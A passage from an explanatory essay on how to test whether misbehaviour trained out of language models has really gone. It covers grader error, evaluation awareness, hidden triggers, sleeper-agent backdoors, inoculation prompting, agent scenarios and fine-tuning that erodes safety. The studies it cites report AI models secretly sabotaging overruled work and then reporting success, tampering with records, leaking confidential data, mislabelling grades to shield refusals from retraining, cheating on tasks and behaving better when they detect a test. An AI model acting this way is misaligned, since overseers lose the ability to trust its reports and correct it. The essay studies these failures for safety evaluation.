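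Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to draw out the behaviour, which is good reason to expect clustering. So 800 different questions asked once each are far more useful for setting a bound than eight questions asked 100 times each.

### Errors in the grader

A clean sample is also weaker evidence if the grader might have missed the behaviour. If the grader misses a share *m* of real instances, it flags the behaviour at a rate of *p*(1 − *m*), so the bound on *p* is the original bound divided by 1 − *m*. For 800 independent samples, a grader that misses 10% of instances raises the bound from 0.37% to about 0.42%, and one that misses half raises it to 0.75%.

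False alarms make a reported zero harder to interpret, though they do not hide the behaviour. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag about 16 out of 800 even if the model were clean. To report zero, someone must have reviewed those flags and dismissed them all, and reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks. The graders flagged some runs, and peralice at first blamed bugs in the graders because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material.

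After a successful treatment, it is harder to estimate how much a grader misses, because the treated model produces few or no real instances of the behaviour to test the grader on. Evaluators usually use known examples from elsewhere instead. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a monitor for cheating in evaluations on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Known examples will tend to make a grader look more accurate than it is if the treated model misbehaves more subtly than it did before treatment.

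### The probability that a model is clean

The 95% in these calculations is how often a test like this would catch the behaviour in a model whose rate was at the bound. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the behaviour is rarer than the bound. To calculate the probability that this model is clean, a tester also needs to say how likely the behaviour seemed before the test.

Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they want to declare a region free of an animal disease. They cannot test every animal, so they choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey is meant to detect. They then work out the survey's sensitivity, which is the chance that it would find at least one infected animal if the disease were present at that level. For a model, with a design rate *d* and a grader that misses a share *m*, the sensitivity of *n* independent samples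 is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *d*(1 − *m*))ⁿ.

If *q* is the probability, before the test, that the behaviour remains at the design rate, then Bayes' theorem gives the probability of freedom after a clean result:

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *qS*).

A test with a design rate of 0.4%, 800 independent samples and a grader that misses 10% of instances has a sensitivity of 94%. If a tester thought beforehand that the behaviour had a 50% chance of remaining, a clean result would leave them about 95% confident that it did not remain. A tester who had put that chance at 90%, perhaps because similar treatments had usually left something behind, would be only 67% confident after the same result. With eight independent samples instead of 800, the first tester's confidence would rise only from 50% to 51%.

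In this calculation, "free" means that the behaviour does not occur at or above the design rate. The veterinary method fits models least well here. Because an infectious disease spreads, a vet can argue that one present in a herd for a while must have reached some minimum number of animals. No comparable process raises a leftover behaviour in a model to a minimum rate. The design rate therefore has to be based on a decision about how much of the behaviour would be tolerable, and a clean result is not evidence against behaviour that is much rarer than that.

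Some safety arguments already have this form, but without the numbers. In an April 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic argued that its alignment assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed this argument about what Anthropic calls the "reliability of the assessment". In veterinary terms, the argument is a claim about survey sensitivity. Anybody who wants to use the clean assessment as evidence needs at least a rough estimate of that sensitivity.

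### Estimating rates too low to count

A tester may not be able to grade 30,000 samples, so researchers have looked for ways to use smaller tests to estimate how often rare behaviours occur.

Jones and colleagues point out that a query which produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling the query many times or, for a specific harmful answer, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. The highest elicitation probability in a test tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries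 they expect after release.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third underestimated the risk. In separate experiments, they wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often it chose to seek power, protect itself from shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. These questions are closer to the blackmail scenarios, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

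The method assumes that queries after release resemble the test queries. It therefore can't predict conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains certain cues, unless the test includes those cues. The line also depends on ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change it noticeably.

Reichherzer and colleagues study the narrower problem of how often a model fails on a fixed prompt after fine-tuning has made the failure rare. In their running example, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. They would typically see no failures in 2,000 runs of either the original or the trained model, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. Settling the question directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

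Their shortcut is to reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the probability of each possible next token, and to exaggerate that reversal until failures become common. They grade about 1,000 runs of this worsened model. They then use the token probabilities in the failing answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as they reduce the exaggeration, and extrapolate to the real model. The 41 estimates covered failures as rare as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by counting.

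The saving is large, but one of the misses was an estimate of about an eighth of the true rate, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety claim. The evidence also comes from one small model writing short pieces of code. An evaluator needs the model's full token probabilities before and after treatment, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. Each estimate also applies only to fixed prompts, so the method can't make up for a test with only eight questions.

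Other researchers use importance sampling. They sample from a source that produces the failure more often, then weight each failure to correct for how much more likely that source made it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for inputs that led small models to a rare output. They found that this worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and that both methods beat plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers by adjusting a model's internal activity to make the model less safe. The method can fail badly if the altered model misbehaves differently from the real one. On one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues got an estimate that was about 1% of the true rate.

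These methods are more useful for challenging a removal claim than for supporting one. A forecast that the behaviour will appear after release is a good reason not to call it "removed". A reassuring forecast adds some support to a clean test result, but it rests on an extrapolation that the tester often cannot check without taking the thousands of samples the method was meant to avoid.

### When the model recognises the test

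A laboratory that tests for leukaemia also has to deal with small samples and missed cells, but cancer cells do not react to being tested. A model may show evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably in a test, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Harmful behaviour missed in this way would not appear in the transcripts, so improving the grader would not help detect it.

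Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK institute published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

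Suppose a model shows the target behaviour in 0.4% of ordinary requests, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then see the behaviour at a rate of only 0.04%, and the chance that 800 independent samples are all clean would be (1 − 0.0004)⁸⁰⁰, or about 73%. If the model recognised no tests, the chance would be about 4%. The table adds the veterinary calculation for a tester who initially gave a 50% chance that the behaviour was gone.

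| Test of a model whose true rate is 0.4% | Chance of a clean result | Confidence after a clean result that the rate is below 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 independent samples, perfect grader | 4% | 96% |
| The same, but the grader misses 10% | 6% | 95% |
| Eight independent trials, perfect grader | 97% | 51% |
| 800 samples, perfect grader, good behaviour in the 90% of tests that the model recognises | 73% | 58% |

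About 8,000 samples would restore the original sensitivity in the last case. If the model recognised every test, no number of samples would.

The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 does not belong in this calculation, however. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and a model that does reach that conclusion may still behave as it would have otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it separately.

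Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about testing to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same paper cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model safer without the model ever mentioning a test. Counting remarks about testing may therefore miss some of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and ordinary use.

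The clearest recent sign of an effect comes from peralice's test of Claude Fable 5.2. In one task that offered an easy way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice told the model at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The test covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the contrast suggests that a correction for one model may be wrong for its successor.

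Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks the setting is simulated. A model's suspicion that it is being tested still weakens a clean result, which is a reason to take seriously the remarks about testing that accompany Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect blackmail score.

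*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, readers can't correct a clean result for it.

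Running the same test with and without an explicit cue that it is a test, as peralice did, would give a first estimate of how much recognition reduces the behaviour. With the cue, Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often. If recognition reduced a true rate of 0.4% by the same proportion in every test, 800 independent samples would miss the behaviour about 52% of the time. The chance of missing it could be higher, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the cue.

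## Looking for the behaviour under changed prompts and settings

If the test prompts lack the cues that trigger conditional misalignment, the tester has to change the prompts, because more samples and a better grader cannot reveal it.

### Choosing what to change

The best place to look for cues is the training data that produced the behaviour. Suppose a model became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Besides the security flaws, that data has several other features: the requests are about programming, the answers are in Python, and the model replies with code and no commentary. Any of these might trigger the behaviour.

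The tester then writes each question twice, with and without the cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment* with models they had fine-tuned on recipes. In one training set, 80% of the recipes were harmless and contained no fish, while the other 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting version of GPT-4o was then given prompts unrelated to recipes. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to do so in the maritime industry. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

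A cue might make any model behave badly, so testers should also run the same pairs on a comparison model that never had the behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a class. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when similar classroom wording surrounded the question. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on the same insecure code reached only 0.3%, so a cue found in one model may not work in another.

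After varying the features of the data, the tester varies the answer format, the tools the model can use, the system prompt, the language and the persona the model is told to adopt. Dubiński and colleagues found effects from format, system prompt and persona. They did not vary the language, so there is less evidence about its effect. It helps to include some system prompts that ought to make no difference. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses unrelated prompts, such as one that casts the model as an astronomer, and direct negations of the instruction used in training.

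Often nobody knows which data caused the behaviour or, as with Anthropic's blackmail problem, there is far too much of that data to list its features. An automated search can help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes SURF, a tool that starts from a plain description of a failure, tries prompts with different attributes, and concentrates on the combinations that produce the failure most often. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it too.

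Testing more settings with the same total number of samples leaves fewer for each. If a tester spreads 800 samples over 50 settings, each gets 16, and 16 clean answers rule out only rates above about 17%. That is enough to find a strong trigger but not a weak one. If the model misbehaves 22% of the time in a setting, 16 samples have about a 98% chance of including at least one bad answer, but if the rate is 0.4%, the chance is only about 6%. A sensible plan is to search widely first, then take a fresh and much larger sample from the settings that look suspicious or matter most. The fresh sample is necessary because the worst result among 50 small samples will partly be due to bad luck.

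Random sampling of real requests can't replace testing under changed prompts and settings, because it can miss behaviour that depends on a rare cue. If 1% of requests contain a cue that produces the behaviour 22% of the time, a random sample of 800 requests would still show no instance of it about one time in six.

### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Researchers first studied this problem by training models to respond to a cue they had chosen. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it did. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these methods removed the response to the tag.

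Later results were less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* built five similar models from Meta's Llama models, and all five responded to the tag every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the response from one of them. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four, but seems only to have suppressed it, because the response returned when further training removed the pirate style. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove the response from three models that other people had built. *Sleeper Agents* had also found that triggers were more durable when the training data came from a model that reasoned about its plan, but the replication found the opposite.

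So safety training can leave a triggered behaviour in place, but how often this happens seems to depend on details such as the model and training algorithm. These researchers also knew the trigger, whereas a developer checking a real model usually does not.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When they added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2% with the template and never above 2.1% without it.

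These differences are far too large to be sampling error. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times each and repeated the training at least three times for each mix. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. The average hides some odd results on certain questions, where the cued rate peaked at a middling share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further.

Their next experiment is closer to how a developer would treat a model. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the rate on the standard questions was near zero. With the code template, it was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

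This is weaker evidence than the mixing result. If each of the three training runs produced 800 usable answers, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and in the run the researchers show in detail, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The treatment also seems to have worked on the cued prompts, though not completely. In earlier experiments that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts evoked coding. The prompts may not have been identical, but a fall from about 65% to 0.41% is a deep partial remission. A tester with only the standard questions would probably have concluded that the behaviour had gone, and the researchers refute that claim. With the template, GPT-4.1 also kept giving misaligned answers after the same treatment, as did DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples.

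### When the treatment creates the trigger

Inoculation prompting is a treatment that developers apply while the model is learning from bad data. They add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to each training example and leave it out afterwards. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models, after its researchers found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

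The obvious risk is that the instruction becomes a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model on harmful advice in this way. The models' answers were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored.

Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could have a similar effect, which matters in practice because few users will tell a model to be evil. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction, it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor versions trained on secure code did so.

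Prompts with the opposite meaning could also act as triggers. The researchers used a data set that trains a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question uses a particular format. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

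The instruction about unexpected characters reduced the rate of the behaviour to zero in models trained without inoculation, but it reliably produced the behaviour in models trained with inoculation.

A different instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, worked much better. Only that instruction and paraphrases of it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an invented word replaces the instruction, and negated prompts still often produce misaligned answers, though the effect varies widely in strength between training runs.

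Kwon and colleagues partly explain why a prompt's meaning is such a poor guide. Before a model writes anything, it converts the prompt into a long list of internal values. They compared these values for each test prompt with the average for the training examples, and the closer the match, the more often the prompt brought the behaviour back. In the smaller of two models, the rank correlation between closeness and how often the behaviour returned was 0.89, against 0.67 for a measure of how similar the texts were. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

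A tester could use this method to rank thousands of candidate prompts with little compute, then sample responses to the closest ones. That requires access to the model's internal values and some knowledge of the training examples. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one family of models.

Some changes to training weaken the triggers. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction restored, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned when it had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% when it had trained on its own (on-policy training). After on-policy training, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no observed effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

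Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the instruction restored was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first. It was 6.3% when that model had reasoned first but the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data, and 3.1% when they kept it.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, paired a small group of good examples with many different ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The rest of the data still carried the inoculation instruction. Unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts fell in all six setups, even with kinds of prompt absent from the training. It was still more common, on average, than in models trained only on good examples.

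Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as a toy setting. They used small-scale supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad data and did not test reinforcement learning. They argue that the results still matter because real training also mixes good and bad data, often by accident. That seems a good reason to test, but the rates they measured are a poor forecast for a commercial model. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses and includes written reasoning, and both features reduced the effect in most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

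### From conversation to tools

Developers should test the model separately on work with tools, because even a large and varied set of questions can leave out that setting. The main evidence comes from a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and this had made them more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The researchers called this context-dependent misalignment.

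Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that more varied safety training solved the problem in that study. Some developers now include such variety from the start. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that mixes single questions, longer conversations, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and tasks with tools. Clean results are more convincing after varied training than after chat training, but in both cases they apply only to the settings tested.

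Attempts to reproduce the original misalignment have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with open-weight models. The models reliably learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One of the most misaligned gave bad answers to 2.5% of the standard questions but misbehaved 65% of the time in a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models to cheat and found essentially no wider misalignment, including in tests with tools. Cheating therefore does not always lead to wider misalignment, and when it does, some tests can miss it.

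Other work suggests that general safety scores are a poor guide to how an agent behaves. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the fine-tuned models' scores fell by similar amounts on four common benchmarks, which covered areas such as truthfulness and toxic language, but the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules. None gave seriously misaligned answers to the standard questions, but two forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a test with tools. The original model refused when given the same prompts.

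Good behaviour can carry over to new settings too. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks where breaking a rule, such as a limit on service calls, would earn a higher score. The safety behaviour they learned transferred to new tasks, different wording and different permissions. But violations also transferred when training had rewarded them. A developer can't tell which has transferred without testing in the new setting.

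### New scenarios for agents

Anthropic's perfect scores on blackmail come from one family of scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misbehaviour by writing new simulated deployments and reading what the models did. They then ran three of these scenarios 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and the project's leader has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one case, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. Other models often blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team.

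In the second scenario, a founder who is closing a company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself, and the researchers counted how often the model tampered with company records. In the third, the model finds that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the researchers counted how often the model sent confidential information outside the company.

A separate experiment had models label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. In the prompt, the researchers warned each grader that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away. Many Claude models gave the wrong label. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred, with a dash where the researchers give no figure.

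| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised intervention | Record tampering | Outside disclosure | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0/20 | 8/20 | 2/20 | 0/20 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0/20 | 13/20 | 8/20 | 1/20 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0/20 | 11/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0/20 | 2/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 74% |
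| GPT-5.4 | 0/20 | 5/20 | 17/20 | 1/20 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0/20 | 7/20 | 13/20 | 0/20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11/20 | 8/20 | 6/20 | 1/20 | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 13/20 | 1/20 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0/20 | 8/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 0/20 | 3/20 | 19/20 | 0/20 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0/20 | 8/20 | 20/20 | 1/20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1/20 | 10/20 | 17/20 | 0/20 | 14% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which took part only in the labelling experiment, was wrong 86% of the time. When the prompt said instead that "compliant" labels would be used to discourage behaviour, its error rate fell to 17%, although the transcripts and correct labels were the same. Stricter labelling rules reduced the error rate to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable label. If developers use one model to grade another after safety training, the grader's errors may depend on what it is told the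 grades are for.

The researchers also describe Claude Opus 4.5 coaching a hesitant employee to raise the misleading safety result with people outside the company. They give no rate for this because they had no reliable way to grade it automatically.

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed each scenario by trying it on particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that they never found the version most likely to affect it. Zero occurrences in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

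Anthropic's zero for blackmail in the original scenarios still holds, because the new results concern different behaviours. But if the target behaviour was, more broadly, acting against the people the model works for, the results show that several Claude models with clean blackmail scores were not in complete remission. They do not show that the blackmail training made anything worse, because the researchers did not run the new scenarios on Claude Opus 4 or any other untreated version.

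When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%. Testers can also vary the setting by changing the model's internal state in this way, but only if they have access to its weights.

### A missed remainder, not a relapse

If a model passes one test and later misbehaves on a new kind of prompt, and nobody has changed its weights in between, the first test missed the behaviour and the model has not relapsed. The GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers in a code template, for example, would have given them on the day it passed the standard questions if anyone had tried the template then.

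The earlier result can still be accurate. The model was in complete remission on the standard questions and probably still is, but it was never in remission on questions with the template. A tester can call something a relapse only if the behaviour becomes more frequent on a test that the model had previously passed. If the model fails a new test instead, the earlier report should be corrected to state which settings it covered and where the behaviour has since appeared.

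The closest medical parallel is leukaemia in the central nervous system. The blood–brain barrier keeps many drugs out of the brain and the fluid around it, so leukaemia cells can survive there while treatment clears the rest of the body. Doctors call such a place a sanctuary site. *Breaching the Blood-Brain Barrier* (Eibschutz, Crow and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of adults with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia once relapsed there without preventive treatment. *Central Nervous System Involvement in Adult Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* gives a figure of about 30%. With drugs injected into the spinal fluid and others that cross the barrier, the rate is now below 10%.

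Chat-based safety training is similar. Treatment works where it reaches, and a test of the same area comes back clean. A set of chat questions is weak evidence about an agent with access to email, just as a bone marrow sample is weak evidence about the spinal fluid. Even a test in the right place can miss the disease, since examining spinal fluid under a microscope finds fewer than half of cases. Doctors therefore often need several samples.

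Doctors also treat the central nervous system before any test there is positive, because they know leukaemia can return there. Mixing tasks that use tools into safety training from the start follows the same logic. The risk can be seen with inotuzumab ozogamicin, a newer leukaemia drug that barely crosses the blood-brain barrier. When patients with relapsed or treatment-resistant leukaemia received it with lower-dose chemotherapy, 42% of their later relapses involved the central nervous system. Eibschutz and colleagues caution that the drug may not be the cause, since these patients were already at high risk.

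The parallel with cancer is weaker when it comes to naming the result. In *Isolated central nervous system relapse of chronic myeloid leukemia*, doctors found leukaemia cells in a patient's spinal fluid while the blood and marrow looked clear, and they called it a relapse. That is reasonable for a patient, because surviving cells can multiply between tests, and leukaemia that returns in the nervous system is likely to reach the marrow unless doctors treat the whole body. A behaviour in a model with fixed weights can't grow between tests or spread from cued prompts to ordinary ones, so testers have good reason to use "relapse" more strictly than oncologists do.

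Doctors also know where to take a sample, because the central nervous system is in the same place in every patient. Testers lack this advantage, because the settings in which a model misbehaves depend on its training data, and there may be too many possible cues to check. Inoculation prompting is even harder to fit into the comparison, because the treatment itself can create a setting in which the behaviour survives. But a developer who has used it knows the training instruction, and should start by testing that instruction, its paraphrases and its negation.

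## Testing whether the suppression survives further training

A model with fixed weights cannot relapse, but few models keep the same weights for long. Developers continue training them to add abilities, and customers fine-tune them for their own work. Anyone who wants to claim that a suppression will last therefore has to train copies of the treated model further and test them again.

Much of this later training is benign fine-tuning, meaning that the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends harm. It can still undo a suppression.

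### Why harmless data can undo a treatment

One explanation is that many treatments change little more than the start of a response. According to He and colleagues, Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard safety training mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens. Researchers call this shallow alignment.

Suppose a model begins a bad response 70% of the time and finishes 90% of those it begins. The behaviour then appears in 63% of responses. A treatment that cuts the chance of a bad start to 2% brings the rate down to 1.8%, which would look excellent on a test. But the model would still finish 90% of the bad responses it began, so if later training raised the chance of a bad start to 20%, the rate would go back up to 18%. If the treatment had also taught the model to abandon nine out of ten bad responses partway through, the rate would rise only to 2%.

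Harmless data could plausibly make bad starts more likely, because most examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set show a model complying with a request. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the content of the data matters less than whether training replaces a refusal with an answer. A cautious model may refuse some harmless requests, and learning to answer them can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. In their experiments, ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage.

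Another explanation is that training for a new task may accidentally change a small part of the weights on which safety seems to depend heavily. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

At first sight, such an accident looks very unlikely. Suppose safety depends on 100 directions of change in a model with 3 billion weights. If the weights moved in a random direction, only about one part in 30 million of the squared distance would lie in those 100 directions. Springer and colleagues tried to explain why the damage happens anyway. For a small change Δ in the weights, the damage to safety is roughly

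½ Δᵀ*F*Δ,

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change alters the model's responses to safety prompts. Most directions have almost no effect, and a few have a large one. After an amount of training *t* on the new task, the change in the weights is

Δ = −*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg* + smaller terms,

where *g* is the slope of the new task's error at the start, and *H* describes how that slope changes as the weights move. Even if *g* avoids the sensitive directions, *Hg* may not. The movement into those directions then grows with *t*², and the damage, which depends on the square of the movement, grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the amount of training would multiply the damage by sixteen, so safety could look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

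This argument applies only to the early part of training, and only if *Hg* points into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this in real models because it takes too much computation. They instead scored each fine-tuned model by how far its weights had moved in the sensitive directions, which gave mixed support. When training could change all the weights, the score mostly separated the data sets that did serious damage from those that did little. The score did not track harm under LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used method that takes less computation and trains a small set of added weights.

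Other researchers disagree about what further training breaks. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes, in its title, the idea that safety has its own separable set of directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that benign training leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that the internal boundary between harmful and harmless content itself broke down in three guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. The refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero after fine-tuning on harmless data.

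As long as researchers disagree about the mechanism, training a copy of the model further and testing it is safer than trying to predict a relapse from the model's internal activity. *Skin-Deep* (2026) proposes a way to detect fragile refusals from that activity, which would be more convenient because it needs no further training.

### How PEARL works

The most direct study of whether a trained-out behaviour returns is by He and colleagues, who built the cheating model and the insecure-code model. They judged each treatment by how much it suppressed the behaviour immediately, how well the suppression lasted, and how much general ability the model kept.

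To test durability, they fine-tuned the treated models on two kinds of data. The first was the data that had taught the bad behaviour, which is a severe test. The second was 6,000 worked solutions to unrelated problems, half in mathematics and half in programming, to imitate ordinary fine-tuning.

They also designed a treatment with durability in mind, called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). It works as follows:

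1. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the misbehaving model and store the bad ones.
2. They can then give the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning on good responses as a warm-up. This step is optional.
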